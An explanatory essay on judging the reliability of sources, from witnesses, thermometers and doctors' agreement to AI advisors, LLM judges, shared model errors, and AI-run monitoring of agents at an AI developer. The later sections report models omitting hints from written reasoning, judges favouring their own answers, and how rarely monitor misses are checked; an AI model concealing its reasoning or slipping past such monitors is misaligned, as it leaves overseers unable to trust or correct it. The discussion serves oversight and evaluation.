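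Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this last tendency by showing people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author described global warming as a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values considered him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors described it as a low risk, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second considered them experts.

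These participants behaved as if they were on a cognitive island, although outsiders can check a good deal of climate science. Judging an expert by his conclusions is sometimes reasonable. The homeowner would be right to think less of an engineer who denied that there was a crack in her wall when she could see it. The participants would have been equally justified if they had good evidence of their own about how dangerous global warming is. Without it, they were using an opinion they could not support to dismiss the people best placed to correct it.

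## What consistency and agreement show about reliability

Someone who cannot check an expert's answers against the truth can still check whether they are consistent with one another or with other experts' answers. Either check could fail, because an expert may contradict himself or his colleagues, whereas Roxanne's tally of her fuel gauge's readings could only favour the gauge. Passing such a check is therefore stronger evidence of reliability than her tally was, but how much stronger depends on what besides reliability could have made the answers agree.

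### One witness with a long story

In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* (2013), Matthias Steup calls it foolish to use a crystal ball, which is plainly unreliable, to confirm its own reliability. He calls it dogmatic to consider a witness reliable solely because the witness says so. But if a witness provides a rich body of testimony, Steup thinks a hearer can judge the witness's reliability by examining that testimony critically. He calls this bootstrapping too, which is a loose use of the word, since a critical hearer doesn't count each statement as a success.

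Steup's defence of the procedure starts with the case of memory. Nobody can argue that her memory is reliable without using it, so if epistemic circularity ruined every argument that involved it, no argument for the reliability of memory could succeed. He thinks arguments for the reliability of anything else, even a car, would fail too. An owner who calls her car reliable because it has started every morning this winter is relying on her memory of those mornings.

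To see what a critical hearer can learn, suppose that an insurance investigator interviews the man who saw a van dent the parked car. She asks him five pairs of yes-or-no questions, spaced out so that he doesn't notice that both questions in a pair have the same answer. Early on, for example, she asks whether the van was going uphill, and later whether it was heading towards the church, which stands at the top. If he is right 90% of the time and his mistakes are unrelated, his answers to a pair match when he is right twice or wrong twice:

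0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A witness who was guessing would match on half of the pairs on average. If all five pairs match, the likelihood ratio in favour of the accurate witness is (0.82 / 0.5)^5, or about 12. The investigator's evidence is only that the witness gave these answers, so she has not taken his word for anything.

But an inaccurate witness need not be guessing. A liar who had prepared his story thoroughly would match on every pair, whereas the honest witness would match on all five only 37% of the time. Perfect consistency is therefore 2.7 times as likely from the prepared liar as from the honest witness. A man who sincerely described a different accident, in the next street, might be as consistent as the honest witness. So might a man who gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, since he would also match on 82% of the pairs.

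The investigator can infer from the matching answers that they have a stable source, but that source could be a memory, a script or a fixed mistake. To find out which, she can ask about things a liar would not have thought to prepare, such as what the driver behind the van did. A long, detailed story gives her more of these questions to ask and more places where the answers might conflict.

### Regnault's thermometers

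People ordinarily test a thermometer by comparing it with one they know to be reliable, and *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* gives this as an example of a sound procedure. But at one time nobody knew of a reliable thermometer. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists managed without one.

Makers marked a thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between the marks into equal degrees, but even the marks were hard to fix. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts that in 1776 the boiling points marked on the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled.

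Between the marks, thermometers with different liquids disagreed much more. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's book, gives an example where a mercury thermometer reads 50°, an alcohol thermometer 44° and a water thermometer 26°. To tell which is right, one has to know how each liquid expands as it gets hotter, but finding that out requires measuring temperature. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means concerning a law of nature).

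De Luc tried to solve it in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating how warm the mixture should be. Where he calculated 40°, mercury read 38.6°, alcohol 33.7° and water 19.2°, so he concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water by each degree. The chemist John Dalton objected that mixing water was of little use for finding true temperatures until someone settled whether this was so.

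In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. He called this agreement *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed the test because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5° and one made of ordinary glass read 354°. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled at different densities. Up to about 340°, they never differed by more than 0.3°.

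The test relies on what Chang calls the *principle of single value*: a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. He doesn't think logic or experience can prove this, but people cannot accept anything that violates it as real. If the principle holds, two thermometers that disagree cannot both be right, so Regnault could show that mercury thermometers were in error without knowing the true temperature. He could not use the test to show that air thermometers were right, because they would all agree on the wrong temperature if air expanded unevenly as it warmed and did so equally at every density.

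Regnault also found that a thermometer filled with a different gas read almost 3° lower than an air thermometer at about 320°. According to NYU's notes, there might have been several types whose thermometers agreed with others of the same type but not with those of other types, and he could not then have used his test to choose between the types. It was also possible that no type would pass.

Regnault's apparatus also involved a circularity. To correct for the small amount of air in its connecting tubes, he measured the temperature there with mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited. Chang defends him because the tubes held too little air for an error to matter much, and because mercury and air thermometers nearly agreed at those temperatures. Regnault also judged the final readings by whether they agreed, not by how he had obtained them. Chang calls this way of working *epistemic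 iteration*. Scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

Evidence that air thermometers were accurate as well as consistent came from a temperature scale that did not depend on the expansion of any substance. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined this scale by the theory of heat engines. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, his experiments with James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with it in practice.

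*Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* proposes that reliabilism also require outside testing. A reliable method would then justify a person's beliefs only if it had been appropriately tested by her other methods, which would exclude Roxanne's bootstrapping. The proposal needs an account of what counts as another method. For example, two thermometers filled with air at different densities are separate instruments, but neither can reveal an error that comes from air itself.

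### Witnesses who agree

Sources that work in different ways are less likely to share an error. The French physicist Claude Pouillet estimated the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature electrically. None had an established record in such cold, but Granados Mateo reports that they converged on about −40°C, close to the modern value of −38.8°C. Chang makes a similar point about the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. In a passage that NYU quotes, Chang says that the standards of Wedgwood's critics were as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was "their agreement with each other".

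In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic account of why such agreement is convincing. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. Each report alone deserves little confidence, but the witnesses could have told so many different false stories that they would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

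Suppose that a town has 1,000 numbered vans, and any of them might have dented the car. Each witness names the right van 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 999 at random. If one witness names van 417, the likelihood ratio is

0.1 / (0.9 / 999) = 111

Since the prior odds were 1 to 999, the probability that it was van 417 rises to 10%. If a second witness also names van 417, the odds increase by another factor of 111 and the probability rises to 92.5%. If a third does too, it rises to 99.9%.

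This calculation assumes that the witnesses' reports are conditionally independent and that each witness has some credibility. Even a 1% chance that the second witness copied the first would lower the probability after two reports from 92.5% to about 53%. Two mistaken witnesses would pick the same wrong van by chance only about once in a thousand times, so copying, even at 1%, would be by far the most likely explanation of a shared mistake. If the second witness were certain to repeat the first, as the followers of Goldman's guru repeat him, the second report would add no evidence.

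A witness can have some credibility without being right more often than not. These witnesses are wrong nine times out of ten, but each is 111 times more likely to name van 417 if it is the right van than if it isn't. A witness who drew a number from a hat would be equally likely to name van 417 in either case. Three such witnesses would all name van 417 only once in a billion times, but because that is equally unlikely whichever van hit the car, their agreement would leave the probability that it was van 417 at 1 in 1,000.

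### How much coherence can do by itself

Laurence BonJour, in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), argued that Lewis's witnesses need no initial credibility. As long as they are independent, he thought, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if they are known to be habitual liars. BonJour was defending *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. If each belief first needed some credibility of its own, fit alone could not justify it.

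Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation*, a discussion of a book by the philosopher Ted Poston, states a common objection to coherentism, that coherence seems able to transmit or enhance justification but not to create it. Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) makes a version of this objection precise. If witnesses are conditionally independent and each report on its own has a likelihood ratio of 1, their agreement also has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the ratios multiply.

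BonJour's claim still seems right to many people because, if three witnesses who had supposedly drawn numbers from a hat all named van 417, most hearers would stop believing that the numbers came from a hat. That is sensible if they weren't certain of it to begin with. Suppose a hearer thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that all the witnesses saw the accident and are telling the truth, and that otherwise they are all lying, each inventing a wrong number without consulting the others. One report then gives her no evidence, because a witness names van 417 with probability 1/1,000 whether or not it hit the car. But after two matching reports she should be 50% confident that it did, and after three, 99.9%.

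Olsson's result does not rule this out, because the reports are not conditionally independent. The witnesses never conferred, but they are either all truthful or all liars, so one true report makes another more probable. Agreement among individually worthless reports can therefore be convincing, as BonJour thought. It is convincing here because the hearer initially gave truth-telling some probability and collusion none. If she had thought collusion on a false number as likely as truth-telling, no amount of agreement could have raised her confidence above 50%.

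There is also no measure of coherence that can guarantee that, of two stories, the one whose parts fit together better deserves more confidence, even if the same witnesses report both and the stories were equally probable beforehand. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson reached a similar result.

An example shows why. Suppose that three independent witnesses each report one part of a three-part story, and that every report is L times more probable if that part is true than if it is false. Let a₀ be the prior probability that all three parts are true, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ the prior probabilities that exactly one, two or three are false. Each false part makes the reports L times less probable, so after hearing them the probability of the whole story is

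a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/L + a₂/L² + a₃/L³)

The table applies this formula to two stories.

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| All parts true (prior) | 5% | 5% |
| One part false (prior) | 30% | 20% |
| Two parts false (prior) | 0% | 70% |
| All parts false (prior) | 65% | 5% |
| Confidence in the whole story if L = 2 | 18% | 15% |
| Confidence in the whole story if L = 10 | 62% | 65% |

Story A deserves more confidence than story B when the witnesses are weak, but less when they are better. How well a story's parts fit together doesn't depend on who reports them, so a measure of coherence has to rank the two stories the same way in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. A defender of coherence can dispute what ought to stay equal when comparing two stories, but the example still shows that nobody can judge how strongly a story's coherence supports it without some idea of how reliable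 its sources are.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Sometimes agreement itself can provide that idea. Suppose that three doctors each look at the same large set of X-rays and say whether a bone is broken, and that nobody ever finds out the right answers. Half of the bones are broken. Each doctor has a fixed accuracy, which is the same for broken and unbroken bones, and the doctors' mistakes are conditionally independent. With accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, doctors 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

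A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Multiplying out, doubling and subtracting 1 gives

2A₁₂ − 1 = 4p₁p₂ − 2p₁ − 2p₂ + 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 measures how far a doctor's accuracy is from guessing. It is 1 for a doctor who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Call it d. Each pair of doctors then gives one equation:

d₁d₂ = 2A₁₂ − 1

d₁d₃ = 2A₁₃ − 1

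d₂d₃ = 2A₂₃ − 1

Two doctors would not be enough, since their single equation has two unknowns. An agreement rate of 74% could come from accuracies of 90% and 80%, or from 98% and 75%. With three doctors, there are three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

d₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose that doctors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the X-rays, doctors 1 and 3 on 66%, and doctors 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand sides of the three equations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so d₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. If d₁ is 0.8, then d₂ is 0.6 and d₃ is 0.4, and the doctors' accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

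But d₁ could also be −0.8, in which case the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the doctors would agree exactly as often. Collecting more X-rays would not help to decide between these solutions, because swapping "broken" and "unbroken" in every answer leaves every agreement rate unchanged. Deciding between them requires outside information. One X-ray with a known answer would be strong evidence, and so would good reason to think that doctors do better than chance.

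The method is also sensitive to small errors in the agreement rates. If doctors 2 and 3 agreed on 60% of the X-rays instead of 62%, the estimate for doctor 1 would rise from 90% to 94%. Even with 1,000 X-rays, chance can easily move a rate by two percentage points.

Shared mistakes are a worse problem, because collecting more X-rays does not reduce them. Three copies of a source that is right 60% of the time always agree, so the formula gives each copy an accuracy of 100%. The formula also overestimates accuracy in less extreme cases. Suppose three doctors are each right 80% of the time, but all three misread one X-ray in ten and err independently on the rest. Any two of them agree on about 82% of the X-rays, and the formula puts their accuracy at 90%, because it counts agreement on a mistake as a sign of accuracy. No one could detect this error from the agreement rates of three sources.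 The same problem arises with AI models, which often share mistakes.

Adding a fourth doctor allows a partial test of the assumptions. Four doctors form six pairs, which gives six equations for four unknowns. If the doctors err independently, d₁d₂ × d₃d₄ must equal d₁d₃ × d₂d₄, since both are the product of all four values. If the agreement rates clearly violate this, an assumption is false. But four doctors who always gave identical answers would also pass, because both sides would equal 1.

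### Dawid and Skene's method

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method, for cases where several clinicians record the same facts about patients and nobody knows the truth. In their example, five anaesthetists had assessed how fit 45 patients were for an anaesthetic. The method works in steps:

1. Start with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's answer for each patient.
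2. Compare each doctor's answers with the guess to estimate how often the doctor makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for each patient, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it would give no weight to a source like the witness who called every van white. It still assumes conditional independence, and its result depends on the starting point. Starting from the majority's answer usually leads to a solution in which most of the doctors are better than chance, so this choice replaces the outside information that the three-doctor calculation needed.

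Later researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. Jacob Whitehill and colleagues (2009) allowed questions to differ in difficulty, because even people who never confer tend to miss the same hard questions. Emmanouil Platanios, Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell (2014) estimated the accuracy of computer classifiers from their agreement rates, and allowed for dependent errors by looking for the solution with the least dependence. Because it prefers that solution, their method cannot detect identical copies, since perfect sources, which share no errors, would also always agree.

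### Reliability as a hypothesis

Dawid and Skene's procedure looks circular because it uses the doctors' answers to determine how far to trust the doctors. Tomoji Shogenji's *Self-Dependent Justification Without Circularity* (2000) defends this general kind of reasoning, in which beliefs produced by a process help to support the claim that the process is reliable. He argues, as he later did about testimony, that a person can treat reliability as a hypothesis without presuming it to be true.

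In the later paper, Shogenji explains that "assumption" can mean something a person takes for granted, something she accepts until contrary evidence turns up, or something she merely supposes to see what follows. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician assumes that there is one and derives a contradiction. Her proof does not depend on there being a largest prime. Someone who tests her own memory can likewise suppose that it is reliable, work out what her memories should then be like, and check whether they are.

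Suppose someone seems to remember posting a letter, getting a reply and being annoyed by it. If her memory works, she should remember these events in an order that makes sense. If it assigned dates at random, she would have only a one in six chance of doing so. Ten such sequences, all in a sensible order, would favour working memory over random dating by a likelihood ratio of up to 6^10, or about 60 million. Her premises are only that she *seems* to remember these things, so Steup can defend memory this way without assuming that its reports are true. The argument also explains why Alston was right to give weight to self-support that could have failed.

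She cannot hold ten sequences in mind at once, so by the last one she has to remember how the earlier ones turned out. If her memory is faulty, her record of the test may be too. Shogenji could rightly reply that she is using her memory to carry out the test, not taking its reliability as a premise, but the 60 million figure still applies only if her record is accurate.

The other difficulty is that the hypothesis of random dates is easy to defeat. People often reconstruct a half-forgotten event in whatever way makes sense to them, and a memory that worked entirely like this would also give her ten sensible sequences. She can test for that by looking for the letter. But no such search could exclude Bertrand Russell's possibility that the world sprang into existence five minutes ago, complete with people who remember a past that never happened. The letter would be in the drawer and every memory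 would fit. This hypothesis predicts exactly the same evidence as a reliable memory, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and she can reject it, if at all, only because it was improbable from the start.

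## Evidence about AI advisors that AI systems produce

Someone deciding how far to trust an AI advisor can ask it about itself, have another AI system grade its answers, read its developer's reports or look up its test results. AI systems now produce at least some of the evidence in all four cases. A user who simply believes an advisor's account of its own reliability relies on self-verification, which is weak evidence when good and bad sources would give much the same account. A second AI system that grades the advisor is a separate source, but it may share the advisor's mistakes. Developers' reports and test results usually combine AI systems' judgements with human ones and with facts that anyone can check, such as whether a program runs.

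Most AI advisors are *language models*, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to give useful answers.

### What models report about themselves

A model can describe itself correctly without having examined itself. For example, it may call itself a "transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to, as Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey calls such a report *ungrounded*. The same model would have named a different design if its developers had trained it to.

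Researchers can check whether a model's reports about itself are grounded by testing whether it predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such a test by Binder and colleagues. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of what the first had done. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it had information the records did not contain. The researchers compared each prediction with what the model actually did, so they did not have to trust its word. However, they got this result only on simple tasks.

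Other comparisons have found less evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to those sentences when predicting text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes most of models' apparent advantage in reporting on themselves to the similarity between the model making the report and the model being described. A woman may guess her twin's opinions well because the two think alike, and a model may predict itself well for the same reason.

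Researchers disagree about whether a model introspects when it correctly infers its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its next word. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe one such case and count it as minimal introspection, but they don't count a model's account of how it wrote a poem. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that anyone can guess the temperature by reading the text, since a high setting produces strange sentences. The study therefore compared how well models judged sentences they had just written with how well they judged sentences by a different model. Four models judged whether the sentences came from a low setting (0.5 or below) or a high one (1.5 or above). The researchers concluded that the models had no special access to their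 own settings.

Lindsey avoided the problem by planting a concept for the model to report. He identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the concept, added it to the model's processing while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Even with the best version of the method, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the concept only about 20% of the time, although it hardly ever reported one when he had planted nothing. If the false alarm rate was 1%, a "yes" had a likelihood ratio of 20, which makes it good evidence that a concept had been planted. A "no" had a ratio of 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.8, so it was very little evidence that nothing had been planted.

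*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) refines this test. Researchers disturbed the model's activity at one of several places in a text and asked the model where the disturbance was, if there was one. They left the visible words unchanged, which rules out that the model was simply noticing something odd in its own earlier output. They also found internal components that affected its answers.

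Questions can also change what they are meant to measure. In *Don't Ask* (2026), researchers asked models to rate their emotion-like states with a number. Measurements of the models' internal activity showed that the question disturbed those states. The ratings did depend on the states, since they changed as expected when the researchers altered a state directly. The researchers concluded that nobody should use such a rating as a measure unless someone has shown that it matches the model's state before the question.

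Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can omit information that affected the answer, though a user might take it for a full report of how the model reached it. The survey describes experiments in which researchers put hints in the questions, and models that used the hints acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. In a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The researchers knew that a model had used a hint because it changed its answer when they added the hint. Ordinary users don't have this comparison, so they can't tell from the written reasoning what it omits.

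The survey calls the evidence on introspection mixed, which seems fair. But even the positive results are about planted concepts and simple predictions, while a person who asks an advisor about a rash or a lease wants to know whether the answer is right. The self-report closest to that question, and the easiest to check, is a statement of confidence such as "I am 90% sure". An examiner can ask the model a thousand questions with known answers, then count how many of the answers it gave with 90% confidence were correct.

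Xiong and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023 and found that the models were overconfident, with most of their stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%. Those models are now old, but the method of correcting for overconfidence does not depend on a model's age. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, a user who knows this can read "90%" as "70%". This correction is safe only for questions like those in the test, and the advisor's claim that a new question is similar would be another self-report.

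### Models that grade answers

People also use language models as *judges*. The judge receives a question and one or more answers, often with a *rubric* that lists what a good answer should contain, and scores each answer or picks the better one. This costs far less than paying experts to read everything. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early studies found that models' verdicts agreed well with people's, but also that judges favoured longer answers and their own answers, and that the order of the answers affected the verdict.

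An AI judge's preference for its own answers is hard to measure because those answers may be better. If a judge picks its own answer in 70 comparisons out of 100, it may be biased, or it may have written the better answer 70 times. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues linked models' preference for their own text to their ability to recognise it. Researchers have since tried to separate that preference from differences in quality.

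*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the score a judge gives its own answer with a *gold judgement*, a stand-in for the answer's true quality. A judge that gives its own answer 8 points when the gold judgement is 7 has overrated it by one. This comparison controls for the answer's quality if the gold judgements are good. But a judge that scores every answer one point too high would show the same gap without favouring itself.

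Hard questions also make it difficult to tell self-preference from poor judging. A model that got a question wrong is likely to judge answers to it poorly, and may choose its own wrong answer for that reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer to the same question from an equally capable model. If the rates were 40% and 36%, only the extra four percentage points would be self-preference. The other 36 would be poor judging, which harms the user just as much but needs a different fix.

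Self-preference sometimes disappears when researchers control for the quality of the work and for differences between judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes a test in which ten models scored their own and each other's selections. In the raw scores, judges rated their own selections higher. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Two judges gave inflated scores and barely distinguished good work from bad. With the controls, the researchers found no significant self-preference on any part of the rubric. The judges still varied a good deal, so some may favor their own selections even though the average is near zero.

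*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers held each answer fixed and compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the rank given by outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. The difference remained after the researchers corrected for the order of the answers and for generous scoring, and removing the rubric did not weaken it. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase, so hiding the names is little protection.

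The medical study shows that judges disagree with outsiders about their own work, but it doesn't show who is right. A model might rate its answer highly because it recognises a correct point that the others missed. Doctors' verdicts or patients' outcomes would be needed to settle who is right. The two studies also gave their judges different tasks, so both results could be correct. Anyone who relies on a judge would do better to have people grade a random sample of the answers it judged than to assume that a general figure for self-preference applies.

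### Mistakes that models share

Having a different model grade a model's work does not make the grader independent, because language models often make the same mistakes. The estimate of three doctors' accuracy from their agreement went wrong for the same reason, when the doctors misread the same X-rays. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions, and counts how often two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option. On one set of questions, they did so 60% of the time. The figure would be 33% if each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random.

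Counting only cases where both models are wrong keeps two accurate models from seeming similar just because both are often right. Errors overlapped more between models that shared a developer or underlying design. They also overlapped more between accurate models, even from different developers, so replacing an advisor and its judge with better models does not remove the problem.

A judge's approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the judge tends to make the same errors as the advisor. Suppose that an advisor and a judge each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and that the judge approves an answer when it matches its own. If their errors are unrelated, the judge approves 80% of correct answers and 6.7% of wrong ones (0.2 × 1/3), a likelihood ratio of 12. Now suppose that the judge is also wrong on half of the questions that the advisor gets wrong, and that it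 picks the same wrong option on 60% of those shared misses. It then approves 30% of wrong answers. Since it is still right on 80% of all questions, it approves 87.5% of correct answers. The likelihood ratio falls to about 3, although both models are still 80% accurate.

The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. Some are more plausible than others, so two models might pick the same one without having learned from similar texts. This possibility matters for explaining the overlap, but it makes no difference to someone using the judge, because a judge that picks the same wrong option as the advisor will approve the mistake whatever the cause.

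*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. Its measure of similarity also uses agreement on correct answers and the probability each model assigned to each option. One judge, a version of Google's Gemma 2, assessed about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Shared mistakes could be identified in both studies because the questions had known answers.

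Work from 2026 looks at families of models, such as the versions that one company sells. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges never grade their own output, so any favouritism must come from something that models in the same family share. The paper also reviews earlier studies that found such favouritism after adjusting for quality, including one by Pombal and colleagues in which judges followed a rubric. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites the same study as evidence that even a fully objective rubric does not eliminate self-preference.

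### Developers that assess their work with their own models

In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research and development its own Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI takes no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

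Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate them. So a Claude model judged how much of the work Claude had led, partly from records of Claude's activity. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The increase from under 1% to 26% is better evidence than the 26% itself. A rater that always exaggerated Claude's part would have exaggerated it in February too, so its bias alone would not explain the increase. This assumes that Anthropic used the same rater for both months and that people and agents had not changed how they write their records. People still need to check the 26%, and they could estimate the share to within about four percentage points by rating 400 randomly chosen tasks.

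Anthropic also relies on AI systems to monitor its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Roughly 30,000 agents are working on its main internal platform at any one time. In August, one monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people see at most one in a million.

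The reviewers can learn from those 50 how often the monitor raises a false alarm about a serious case, but not how often it misses one, because transcripts that the monitor wrongly passes don't reach them this way. To find that out, people would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, and they might need to read a great many if misconduct is rare.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has checked some of Anthropic's claims about the pace of its research, with access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much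 uncertainty. These estimates do not directly test the 26% figure, since Claude could lead many tasks without speeding up the company much.

METR based its result largely on test scores rather than opinions of how useful Claude was. Progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the document accompanying its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

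Staff opinion gave a very different picture, but human evidence about an AI system can be as poor as the system's own. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

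The outside check also corrected Anthropic's account in its next risk report, from August. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

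Readers can't fully check METR in turn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It was free to state its main conclusions, but readers still have to rely on its competence and honesty, much as a patient relies on a cardiologist's.

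### Claude as researcher, monitor and examiner

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project that used Claude models at almost every stage. The project tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to train faults out of other models. The ten faults included deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and answering confidently without knowing. The models being trained were small, with two to seven billion parameters, and came from other developers.

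Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and received a score, then tried again. The score combined three to five tests of the fault. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

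They then took the *geometric mean* of these fractions, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 60% of the distance on two tests and none on the third would get zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. This prevented an agent from scoring well by mastering only one test.

Some tests scored responses by fixed rules, such as matching an answer, and others used a language model to grade them. People chose the tests and inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each before including it. A separate program ran the tests, and the agents never saw the test questions.

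The agents tried about 150 methods for each fault, so the best score will partly be luck even when nobody cheats. If all 150 were equally good and chance moved each score by about two points, the winner would look roughly five points better than it was. The researchers therefore kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden tests, the method with the highest score improved on the untrained model. Improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

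The researchers also tested the repaired models with Petri, a program in which one AI system invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the responses. The repaired models did better on almost every fault. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles, and Claude Opus 4.8 had devised the repair methods, so Petri is a weaker outside check on those methods than a test with fixed answers would be. If the two Claude models share an idea of what honest behaviour looks like, the repaired models could score well for matching that idea.

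The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety and tested them on seven of the faults. The Claude agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. In its summary for a wider audience, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human ones 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas for two days after seeing results while the people could not, and because the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

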